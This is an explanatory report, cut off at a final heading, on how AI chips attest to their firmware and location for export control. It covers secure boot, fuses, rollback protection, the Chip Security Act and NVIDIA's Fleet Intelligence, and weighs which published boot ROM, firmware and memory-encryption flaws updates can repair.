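# Updatable firmware, replaceable keys and algorithms, and separable modules as protection against permanent flaws in AI chip verification

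## How an AI chip vouches for itself, and what can change after sale

Hardware-based verification of AI chips uses a chip, or the board that carries it, to produce evidence for outsiders of where the chip is, which low-level code it runs, or whether its owner has a licence to use it. Interest in these methods comes mostly from export control. The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and US prosecutors have charged smuggling rings with trying to get them there anyway. One set of charges involves more than $160 million worth of processors, according to TRT World. Companies that run large data centres are also interested because they want to know that nobody has tampered with their machines.

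A chip stays in use for years after it leaves the factory, so its flaws may need repair after sale. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million chips with a location-reporting feature, and a year later a researcher finds a flaw that lets an owner forge the reports. A million is a realistic figure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to licensing records, the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers alone by May 2026, although none of those had shipped by then. The manufacturer can repair flaws in some parts of the chip by sending out a file, but flaws in other parts remain until the chip is scrapped.

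Governance logic here means the code and rules by which a chip reports on, or limits, its own location or use for an outside party. Following one chip from power-on to the delivery of a signed report helps show which parts of this logic a manufacturer can still change after sale.

### From power-on to a signed report

AI chip verification relies almost entirely on two cryptographic tools. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Storing 32 bytes is therefore enough to recognise a file of many megabytes.

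A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can compute a number for a given message that nobody without that key could produce, and anyone with the matching public key can check that number. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved that exact message, but not that approving it was a good decision.

Designs differ between manufacturers, but on a chip with the full set of protections the sequence runs roughly like this:

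1. When power arrives, a small processor on the chip starts the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, which the manufacturer fixed in the silicon. Nothing checks the boot ROM. It is part of the root of trust, meaning the component whose correct behaviour all later security checks assume.
2. The boot ROM fetches the next piece of code from a memory on the board, along with a signature and the manufacturer's public key. Anyone holding the board could have rewritten that memory, so the key might be a forgery. The boot ROM therefore computes the key's hash and compares it with a hash that the manufacturer burned into the chip's fuses at the factory. A fuse here is a microscopic element that stores one bit and can change once and never back.
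3. If the key is genuine, the boot ROM uses it to check the signature on the firmware, the low-level code that runs on a chip or board component and that the manufacturer can usually replace after sale. This check is secure boot. Firmware without a valid signature from an authorised key does not run.
4. Last year's firmware still carries a valid signature after the manufacturer has found a hole in it, and an owner who likes the hole could reinstall it. Rollback protection blocks this with a counter that only increases: the chip refuses firmware older than the version that the counter sets.
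5. During start-up the chip hashes each piece of firmware before running it and stores the result where later code cannot overwrite it. Engineers call these stored hashes measurements.
6. An outside verifier, usually a server, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with its measurements, using a device key: a private key that belongs to this one chip and is supposed never to leave it. The result is an attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it runs.
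7. The verifier checks the signature, then checks a certificate from the factory that ties the device key to a genuine chip. It makes sure that the random number is the one it just sent, because a recording of an older report would contain a different one. Finally it compares the measurements with the values for approved firmware.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses secure boot and rollback protection for AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run AI models. The report develops a proposal called FlexHEG, which would put a tamper-protected, updatable "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip. It also describes two complications to the sequence above. First, an accelerator contains several components, made by different companies and each with its own firmware, so the firmware has more than one signer. Second, someone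 with physical access can defeat secure boot's signature check on some devices.

Each step relies on the ones before it. If an attacker gains control at the boot ROM level, the chip can report the hash of approved firmware while running something else, and the verifier receives a valid signature on a false statement. Even a true attestation only identifies the firmware, so a chip whose approved firmware contains a bug still passes the check.

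### What can change after sale

The parts of this chain fall into five groups according to what it takes to change them once the chip is in a customer's rack.

| How the part can change | Typical parts | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Boot ROM; circuits that carry out the cryptography | A new chip |
| Once, in one direction | Fuses, which hold the hash of the manufacturer's key and, in many designs, the rollback counter | Unused fuses, and a command that the chip accepts |
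| By signed update | Firmware of the chip and of other components on the board | New firmware with a valid signature, and somebody to install it |
| Freely | Programs on the host computer; the verifier's software and its list of approved firmware | An ordinary software release |
| By hand | Removable components such as a network card or a management controller | A spare part, a technician and access to the machine |

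Fuses allow changes after sale only if the manufacturer left some unused. The manufacturer can then retire a compromised signing key and burn in the hash of another, but each such repair permanently uses up fuses.

A locked-in flaw is a flaw in deployed chips that only replacing hardware can fix. Based on the table, a mistake in the boot ROM or the cryptographic circuits is locked in from the day of sale, and a mistake in the fuse contents is locked in once the spare fuses run out. Mistakes in firmware and ordinary software are not locked in, provided that the parts that check updates still work. A flaw in a network card is an intermediate case, because the card must be replaced but the far more expensive AI chip can stay in place.

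So where a flaw is can matter more than how large it is. A small error in the boot ROM stays for the life of the chip, while a large one in the server program that works out the chip's location might take an afternoon to correct.

Software can be updated after sale, but the owner of the machine can change it too, and for export control the owner may be the adversary. Petrie and Aarne compare four places to put new verification functions, and the choice is largely a trade-off between speed and security. Building them into the chip or its circuit board gives the best protection and the best access to data, but takes the longest. Separately manufactured parts can be added to existing accelerators sooner, but an attacker may find them easier to detach. Firmware and software are quickest, but they rely on whatever hardware security the devices already have. Firmware is better protected than software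 on the host computer, which the owner can simply modify or replace. A chip with secure boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so the manufacturer can update it after sale but the owner can't change it at will.

### How long a locked-in flaw lasts

Petrie and Aarne also give the figures needed to estimate how long chips with a locked-in flaw would remain in use. They asked how long accelerators with FlexHEG hardware would take to displace accelerators without it, and the same arithmetic applies to corrected chips displacing faulty ones.

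Using data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, they estimate that an old generation of chips stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. Getting a change into all the leading accelerator designs takes, as a rough guess, another 1 to 4 years before that launch, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer began work on a corrected design in January 2027, the faulty generation would stop being useful for frontier development between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034.

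The redesign figure is the less certain of the two. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, does not publish its engineering timelines, so Petrie and Aarne rely on sources that give about three years for a major architectural change. They are also estimating the time needed to add a whole new subsystem to every leading design. Correcting a few lines of boot ROM in one company's chips is a smaller job, so the lower end of the range is probably more accurate for many locked-in flaws.

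Other factors increase the total. It counts only from when the manufacturer begins work, so the year in which nobody had noticed the flaw must be added. Unless the manufacturer halts sales, the number of faulty chips keeps growing during the redesign. The displacement figure depends on the present pace of growth, with each new generation adding so much computing power that the old one becomes a small share of the whole. If growth slows after 2030, as Petrie and Aarne think possible because of limits on electricity, old chips will matter for longer. Chips that are no longer useful for frontier development may also stay in use. A chip too old to train a leading model can still run one, and a regulator who wants to know where it is will still be relying on its faulty reports.

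*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms and how close each is to working, gives a second estimate. For on-chip metering, in which the chip counts its own computations, it cites 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years until enough chips have it, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. This estimate agrees with the FlexHEG range but is not fully independent of it, because Ansari takes the numbers from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues, and Onni Aarne is also one of the two people behind the FlexHEG estimate. Ansari's main worry is that this lead time is about as long as chip manufacturing will stay concentrated enough for hardware rules to be enforceable. If that is right, a first attempt with a permanent flaw could use up most of the time available for a second.

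### What NVIDIA's chips already do

Much of the attestation chain is already in commercial use. NVIDIA offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence to owners of its data-centre GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computing. According to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the service is free and the company's technical description of it dates from May 2026.

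According to that description from NVIDIA, the customer installs a small open-source program, the agent, on the computers that host the GPUs. The agent collects data such as temperature, power and errors, and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service. It changes nothing on the host. For the integrity check, the agent obtains signed measurements from the GPU, backed by certificates on the device that chain back to NVIDIA's root of trust. It sends these measurements to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, where a program compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA generates the reference values when it builds the GPU's start-up firmware. The check runs daily or on demand.

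Before the release, an NVIDIA official told reporters that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers that NVIDIA runs, TRT World reported. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server's request cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply shows much less, because network congestion can also delay replies from a chip that is where it should be. The method also assumes that the reply came from the chip itself and not from a stand-in closer to the server. Signing the reply with the device key is the natural way to ensure this.

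Judged by the table above, most of Fleet Intelligence is easy to repair. The agent, the method for estimating location and the reference values are all ordinary software, much of it on NVIDIA's own servers, so NVIDIA could correct a mistake in them without changing any chips. The keys and the silicon that protects them are harder to repair, and every signed report depends on them.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that its Fleet Intelligence software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that it would require "neocloud" providers (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use it. Customers are to use the software to show the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. NVIDIA was more guarded when it presented the tool in December 2025, confirming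 to Reuters that the software could identify the country a chip was in but not saying whether that would help against smuggling, according to Infobae.

The 100,000 figure is NVIDIA's own count and covers only chips whose owners chose to install the agent, which a smuggler has no reason to do. Attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Owners of the older Hopper chips get the monitoring without attestation. Hopper chips include the H200, which the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let NVIDIA sell to approved Chinese customers. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether such features could act as backdoors, which the company denies.

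### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make verification, now optional, a condition of export. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The committee's version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require the Secretary of Commerce to mandate a "chip security mechanism" within one year of enactment for any covered chip that goes to or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Software, firmware, hardware and physical measures would all qualify, as would periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that audits at predictable intervals give a smuggler time to move the evidence.

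The bill would also require chip makers to report credible information about diversion and direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It would not allow anyone to switch off a diverted chip. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a separate bill next year on operating licences, which are signed, expiring permissions that a chip needs to keep working.

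Whether manufacturers can comply is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the requirements as new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him that the company could comply. Infobae relays that they put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the answer, but the November announcement gives his account some support, because a company that requires location checks of its foreign customers presumably thinks they work to some degree.

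As of 3 December 2026 the bill was not law. Its best chance of passing was as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. In November the Senate's version included it, but the Trump administration had yet to endorse it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. By 1 December revised wording was circulating and the House leaders of both parties had spoken in favour of chip restrictions in the final text, as Lau and colleagues report. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation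 to rein in chip sales* (2026) that there was up to a 65% chance of at least a couple of the pending measures passing.

If the one-year deadline stays in the final text, it will largely determine which kind of mechanism comes first. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years just to get new hardware into chip designs, so few manufacturers could meet the deadline with new silicon, and the committee's text requires only techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. That leaves audits, plus software and firmware that would run on top of boot ROMs, fuses and device keys already in the field. Fleet Intelligence, for example, bases its attestation on NVIDIA's confidential-computing technology, which ordinarily protects customers' data. For export enforcement, the same silicon would have to hold up against the chip's owner.

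## The argument for repairable designs, and the flaws a repair can reach

A one-year deadline would leave little time to test the first verification mechanisms. One response is to assume that there will be mistakes and to build the mechanism so that its maker can correct them after sale. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Once chips are in use, somebody will find flaws in their verification features.
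2. Many of those flaws will lie in parts that the manufacturer can change after sale.
3. People will write, approve and install repairs before evaders use the flaws widely.
4. The power to make repairs will do less harm than the flaws it removes.

The argument for repairable designs can lead to two conclusions. The modest one is that manufacturers should make verification features repairable. The stronger one is that governments can therefore require these features sooner, despite their weaknesses, and leave the repairs for later. Someone can accept the first and still reject the second, because the first compares repairable features with unrepairable ones, while the second compares requiring flawed features now with waiting for better ones.

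### Build repairable, or deploy now

The modest conclusion is that a chip with updatable verification features is better than one shipped the same day whose features can't be updated, provided that repairs reach some of the flaws in time to matter and the update path doesn't do more harm than the repairs prevent. Providing an update path is already standard advice for ordinary products. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make hardware and software insecure, treats a missing update path as a weakness in its own right. MITRE's *CWE-1329* covers products with a component that can't be updated to remove vulnerabilities or serious bugs. It recommends requiring every component to be updateable, including read-only memory, and warns that the owner of a product without updates may have to replace it.

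The case for deploying a flawed mechanism this year, rather than a better one some years later, depends on how much harm waiting would do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that factories are making chips with no such mechanism in ever larger numbers, and that every year of delay adds to a stock that is harder to govern. Petrie and Aarne want FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027 for a similar reason, because companies plan huge data centres for 2025 to 2030, and AI development after 2030 may still run on that hardware. The overview of their proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), concedes that early versions may have to compromise on security.

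Suppose manufacturers ship a million chips a year and a sound verification mechanism is two years away. If they wait for it, two million chips will ship with no mechanism. If they deploy a flawed one now, an update can fix those chips later, as long as the flaw is in a part that can be changed. If it can't be changed, the chips still seem no worse off than if they had shipped without the mechanism.

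That arithmetic leaves out the harm that can come from relying on the reports. A regulator that trusts false location reports may approve sales it would otherwise have refused, in which case the flawed mechanism is worse than none. This is a realistic risk, because advocates offer the relaxation of other controls as a benefit. O'Gara and colleagues, for example, suggest that reliable location reports could spare third countries from new export controls. Deploying now is therefore much easier to defend if governments wait to relax any controls based on the reports until the permanent parts have withstood serious attack.

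Both conclusions also need premise 4, which history gives some reason to doubt. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls once they had shown their authority to do so. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from wide adoption, as O'Gara and colleagues recount. An update path for governance logic differs from a wiretap, but whoever controls it can change what the chip reports and possibly whether it runs. Buyers who don't trust that party may prefer a chip that nobody can repair.

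### Does repairability invite careless release?

A manufacturer that can patch a chip later has less reason to test it thoroughly now, because testing delays sales and patching can wait until after them. The incentive to test is even weaker for governance features, because a false location report harms a government rather than the customer, who may welcome it. Ansari similarly worries that policies which ignore determined adversaries will create a false sense of security and delay more robust alternatives.

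The objection would be stronger if manufacturers took more care over parts that can't be repaired. Sometimes they may, but MITRE says designers also leave out update capability to save money, to get to market sooner, or because they simply assume the component is stable. The same hurry can lead to poor testing and to a chip that can't be updated. Engineers who write boot ROMs know that their code is permanent, and serious flaws have still got into it.

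Even if chips are tested carelessly, one that accepts updates is better than one that doesn't, so the modest conclusion still holds. Careless testing is a bigger problem for "deploy now", because that plan depends on early release. Holding the permanent parts to a stricter standard before the first sale would partly address this. O'Gara and colleagues suggest formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component behaves as its designers specified, for the components that matter most to security. They doubt it could be done for every component, which is a reason to keep the permanent part small.

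### Flaws after deployment

The history of security processors strongly supports premise 1, that somebody will find flaws in deployed chips. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects selected code and data from the rest of the computer, including its operating system. Ansari lists published flaws in SGX, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe, and treats them as a warning about how hard such protection is to get right. Researchers who systematically tested protected environments built on TrustZone, a comparable technology from the chip designer Arm, also found continuing design flaws.

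Chip security has mostly protected a user's secrets from other people, which is easier than defending against the chip's owner. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want researchers to test the components designers would naturally reuse, such as protected execution environments and the counters used for rollback protection, before anyone relies on them for governance.

Finding flaws is also getting easier. The microscopes that engineers use to examine chips are falling in price, O'Gara and colleagues report, and machine-learning methods now defeat some established defences against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a chip's power use. Ansari's 2026 survey cites tools that, without human help, rediscovered flaws in small embedded processors previously found only by manual analysis. Those tools reason symbolically about how a program can behave and are not language models,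 so they are only indirect evidence about AI systems that search code for flaws. Such systems would presumably also make flaws easier to find.

Better bug-finding tools also help defenders, but only where flaws can still be fixed. A manufacturer can run a new tool on its firmware and patch the bugs it finds. If the tool finds a flaw in the boot ROM of chips sold three years ago, the manufacturer can't fix it, and attackers can use the same tool to find it. As automated bug-finding improves, there is more reason to keep as much as possible in changeable parts, and deploying a permanent part early becomes riskier.

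Replacing hardware regularly gives some protection. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last around three years, or that buyers upgrade every two. If each generation fixes the last one's flaws, attackers have to start again. But manufacturers can only fix flaws they know about. A boot ROM flaw that became public in 2019 affected seven successive generations of Apple's processors because Apple did not know about it and kept copying it into new designs.

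### A wrong rule or threshold

Premise 2, that many flaws will lie in changeable parts, needs checking layer by layer. "Fixing" a flaw can mean three things. A repair removes the flaw. A workaround leaves it in place but makes it harder to reach, often by switching something off. With detection, an inspector only learns that somebody has exploited the flaw.

The easiest flaw to repair is a bad rule that the chip applies correctly. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to Ansari, the computing power behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold set just below the frontier soon covers models far behind it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the figure to 10^26 and review it periodically.

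Governments can also withdraw rules. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a new order revoked it in January 2025. A chip with that threshold built into its circuits would still be applying it. If the threshold is stored in firmware, a signed update fixes the problem completely.

An update can change a training-compute threshold more easily than it can replace training compute as the measure of a model's ability. Developers can train a large model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays under the threshold with much of the same ability. No threshold makes training compute a good measure of the smaller model's ability. Someone has to devise a better rule, and the chip has to be able to measure whatever that rule refers to.

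### A firmware bug

In 2019 a researcher disclosed Selfblow, an exploit for a flaw in the bootloader of Tegra, NVIDIA's family of chips for mobile and embedded devices. A bootloader is the firmware that prepares a chip to run its main software. According to the researcher's account in 3DTested's *Nvidia Quietly Patches Tegra 'Selfblow' Exploit*, the exploit completely defeated secure boot even on the latest firmware. Threatpost's *Bug in NVIDIA's Tegra Chipset Opens Door to Malicious Code Execution* reports that NVIDIA released a patch, which was possible because the faulty check was in replaceable code.

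The timing is less encouraging for premise 3, which requires repairs to arrive before evaders use a flaw widely. The researcher says he told NVIDIA about the flaw on 9 March and planned to go public on 15 June, and that the company told him a fix would come in May. The flaw was still unfixed on 15 June, 98 days after his report. This is one case and one side's account of it, and NVIDIA may well move faster for a data-centre chip under government scrutiny.

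A finished patch also has to reach the chip. An owner who profits from a flaw has no reason to install the patch, and rollback protection can't force a chip to install newer firmware. Petrie and colleagues propose that the guarantee processor block the AI chip unless it installs an update at regular intervals, for example every three months. If a patch took 98 days to write and an owner then waited the full three months to install it, the flaw would stay open on that chip for more than six months. If the bug exposed the chip's device key, even a prompt patch wouldn't make that key secret again, so the chip would also need a new one.

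### A flaw in the boot ROM

Another Tegra flaw, public since April 2018, was in the boot ROM's recovery mode, which technicians use when a device won't start. NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2018) acknowledged a report that someone with physical access to an older Tegra device could bypass secure boot and run unverified code. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* lists only some Tegra mobile processors from before 2016 as affected. NVIDIA could not rewrite the ROM in chips already sold, so only newer chips were free of the flaw.

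Some companies that had built products around the chip could still work around the flaw. Cisco (2018) identified which of its products contained the Tegra X1 and issued a software update that permanently disables recovery mode. The faulty code remains in the ROM, but the update stops attackers from reaching it. The update also removes a feature that might have rescued a broken device. This workaround only helps if the owner installs the update. Cisco's customers had reason to do so because they wanted their equipment to be secure, but a smuggler with a vulnerable AI chip would not install it.

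Apple's case, in September 2019, affected far more devices. The flaw was in the boot ROM of its A5 to A11 processors, which power the iPhone 4S through the iPhone X. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about security flaws, knew of no practical solution, and only replacing the device guaranteed immunity.

The damage had limits. Restarting the phone cleared anything the attacker had changed, and a separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, still protected the owner's data from anyone without the passcode or fingerprint. The first limit helps little with AI chips, because an owner who wants to cheat can repeat the attack at every start. The second is more useful, because a separate component with its own secrets kept working after the main processor's first code had failed.

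After the flaw was discovered, Apple was still selling the iPhone 8 and some iPads and iPods that had it, although its newer phones, the iPhone XS, XR and 11, did not, according to Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019). Fixing the affected models would have required new masks, the stencils used to print a chip's circuits, and Trail of Bits thought Apple was unlikely to pay for them.

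*usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the research group Paradigm Shift published an exploit on 18 June 2026 for the boot ROM of Apple's A12 and A13 processors, the generations that had escaped the 2019 flaw. The most effective long-term protection is once again to buy newer hardware, according to *New Apple Exploit Exposes Millions of iPhones Worldwide, No Software Fix Available* (Abdullahi). Someone who replaced a phone in 2019 to escape the first flaw had less than seven years before the second became public.

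Designers can make a boot ROM partly repairable by adding fuses that hold small corrections to its code. MITRE rates this as moderately effective. The fuses limit the size and number of patches. Good design can reduce the amount of code that can't be patched, but some of the code that starts the hardware or checks a patch's signature will always be unpatchable, so it has to be right the first time.

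### A limit of memory encryption

The attacks on server processors in autumn 2025 are the hardest case for repairability because the component at fault was working as its maker intended. NVIDIA's attestation draws on confidential computing, which relies on trusted execution environments. These are areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. Data from these areas still has to travel to ordinary memory chips, so the processor encrypts it first.

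Intel and AMD use a deterministic method. The ciphertext *C* depends only on the key *K*, the memory address *a* and the data *m*:

*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *m*)

The formula has no input that changes with every write, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Anyone who can observe the memory can therefore tell when a value repeats. CybersecAsia considers this a design flaw. Mixing in a fresh number at each write would hide the repetition, but the processor would have to keep track of all those numbers, which would take up memory and reduce speed.

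Researchers published two attacks on this layer, Battering RAM and Wiretap, on 30 September 2025. Both need physical access and worked on an older type of memory. A month later, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published a third, TEE.fail, which works on current server memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest protections, SC Media reports. According to the researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, it also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, because NVIDIA's confidential computing uses a protected environment on the host processor as its trust anchor. The threat to location checks depends on whether they rely on attestation from the host processor or only on a key inside the GPU.

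The vendors declined to treat the attacks as defects. Intel says that it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, that the encryption doesn't protect integrity against physical attackers, and that the company doesn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. AMD also considers such attacks out of scope and plans no firmware updates, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The post adds that Intel could not fix the encryption engine by updating its microcode, the replaceable instructions inside the processor. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks as well. None of the three companies makes the exclusion prominent, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

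Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that these protections are meant precisely to defend against someone with physical access. This is debatable for cloud computing, since a customer may reasonably trust the guards at a large provider's data centre. But Schneier is plainly right about export control, where the suspected evader owns the building, so a protection that doesn't cover physical attacks misses the main threat.

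Intel offers a partial workaround, an integrity mode in its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both generations among the platforms that the October research covers. New keys would not last either, because the same weakness would expose them too. The remaining option is to detect tampering. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for the kind of seals and enclosures that nuclear inspectors rely on, which show when someone has interfered. Petrie and Aarne agree that this is enough for verification, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Detection isn't enough for a mechanism that has to stop a chip from working, because the owner may have had months of use by the time an inspector sees the broken seal.

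### What each kind of repair can reach

Keys and algorithms can fail even when all the code is correct. MITRE gives the example of a chip design with a secret key written into its circuits. If the key leaks, the only remedy is to replace the device. The corrected version holds the key in a register, a small store that an authorised user can reload. Algorithms are harder to replace, because chips often carry out cryptography in dedicated circuits for speed. If one of those algorithms becomes unsafe, the hardware must be replaced, according to Ansari, who cites the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group.

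The table lists these flaws alongside the four kinds of change a designer can prepare for. A "new module" replaces a separable module, which is a component that holds the governance logic and that a technician can swap without replacing the AI chip.

| Flaw | New firmware | New key | New algorithm | New module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule or threshold | Repair, if the rule is in firmware and the chip can measure what a better rule needs | No help | No help | Repair, if the module holds the rule |
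| Firmware bug | Repair, once the owner installs it | Needed as well if the bug exposed a key | No help | Repair, if the bug is in the module |
| Exposed key | Stops further leaks if a firmware bug caused them | Repair, if the chip can store a new key and the leak has stopped | No help | Repair, if the key is on the module |
| Unsafe algorithm | Repair, if firmware carries out the algorithm; otherwise none | No help | Repair, if the chip has a way to run it | Repair, if the module does the cryptography |
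| Boot ROM flaw | Workaround at best, unless the designer provided fuses for patches | No lasting help if the flaw exposes keys | No help | Repair, if the faulty ROM is on the module |
| Limit of memory encryption | Partial workaround on some processors | No lasting help, because the new key can leak the same way | Repair in principle, but the algorithm is in the circuits | Repair only if the module takes over the exposed function and lacks the same limit; a tamper-evident enclosure adds detection |

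## Keeping governance rules in updatable firmware

Firmware is an obvious place for governance logic because updates can repair many kinds of flaw, and it may also be the quickest place to add it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how a firmware update alone could make existing AI chips depend on a regulator's permission. It estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, though both figures are rough because chip makers publish little about how their chips work inside.

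The mechanism is offline licensing, a form of operating licence. O'Gara and colleagues compare the licences to temporary passwords. Each licence unlocks a set amount of work, after which the chip slows or shuts down until its operator gets another. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the operator can deliver the licence by any route.

### How a licence switches a chip on

In Petrie's design, a licence is a small file signed by the regulator. It names one chip, carries a licence number, and states how many clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip that runs at 2 billion cycles per second. Clock cycles are a crude measure, but every AI chip can count them, and a regulator who only wants to switch chips on or off doesn't need to know what the chips are computing.

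After secure boot, the chip goes through these steps:

1. It looks for a licence in memory that keeps its contents without power.
2. It checks the licence. The chip named must be this one, the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, and the allowance must make sense (a negative number fails). The signature must match the regulator's public key. That key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware stops the owner from swapping in another.
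3. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records its number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
5. The meter counts down with every cycle. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

The used-licence record in step 4 needs hardware support. If an owner can restore an earlier version of the record, they can reuse one licence indefinitely, and signing the record doesn't help because the earlier version also has a valid signature. Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, which can't be reset. Product documentation for NVIDIA's H100 implies that the chip has the necessary secure memory, since it has rollback protection, but doesn't state how much of that memory is free. Petrie guesses that a typical chip has tens or hundreds of unused bits.

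Firmware licensing would still be vulnerable to physical attacks on the chip. Petrie argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This argument is plausible for a small smuggling ring but much less so for a state.

### Separating the rule from the code that applies it

Petrie's firmware applies a single rule, that the chip must have a licence to compute. The guarantee processor in FlexHEG is meant to apply more complicated rules. It sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect the data and instructions passing in and out, and its firmware can enforce a set of rules about them. Petrie and colleagues give the example of requiring any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation to include particular safety features.

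The limit in such a rule and the code that counts operations towards it can go wrong separately. Large training runs use many chips, so each guarantee processor has to track how much computation the other chips put into the data it receives. Petrie and Aarne propose that each processor keep a list of how many operations every contributing chip has performed, and send the list with its output.

A single running total would be simpler, but it could count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations. With a separate entry for each chip, A's record would show 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B.

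The regulator can fix a limit that is too low by changing a number. If the code double-counts, the guarantee processor needs new code, because the error depends on how often the chips exchange results and no new limit will fix it. In Petrie and Aarne's update process, changing a parameter file (a file of values that the firmware reads) could need fewer approvals than updating the whole system, provided the new values stay within a set range.

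That gives a designer three places to put a rule:

| Where the rule is | What a change takes | What a change can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed circuit | A new chip | Nothing on chips already sold | A mistake lasts as long as the chip |
| Firmware | A new signed release, which the owner must install | Any rule that the hardware can measure and apply | A new release can add bugs, and old releases may stay usable |
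| Parameter file | A new signed file, which the owner must load | Values that the firmware already reads, within the set range | Bugs in the code remain |

The parameter file suits values that people expect to revise, such as a compute threshold. Reviewers can check a few changed numbers much faster than a changed program, and a wrong number can't add a new bug to the code. The permitted range also limits the damage from a bad value, but the designer has to guess years ahead how wide it should be. If the file may set a limit anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, a move to 10^28 needs new firmware. The file also needs its own version number, since an owner who preferred last year's limit could otherwise load last year's file, which still has a valid signature.

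### Why publishing a repair is not enough

Suppose a manufacturer finds a bug in release 5 of its firmware and publishes release 6. Rollback protection blocks release 5 only once the chip's counter has advanced to 6. On a chip already in use, advancing the counter depends on the owner, who may prefer to keep the bug.

The problem also affects chips that never ran release 5 while it was current. If an owner last updated a chip to release 3, its counter will allow release 3 or any later release. The owner can install release 5 even if the manufacturer withdrew it years ago, and then never update again. Petrie warns that owners of chips last updated before a flawed release could exploit that release indefinitely.

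Petrie wants manufacturers to test every release thoroughly, and regulators to check the counter through attestation. If the chip's report doesn't include the counter value, the manufacturer should add it. Regulators need that value to see which older versions the owner could go back to, because the firmware version shows only what the chip is running now.

### NVIDIA's mining limiter

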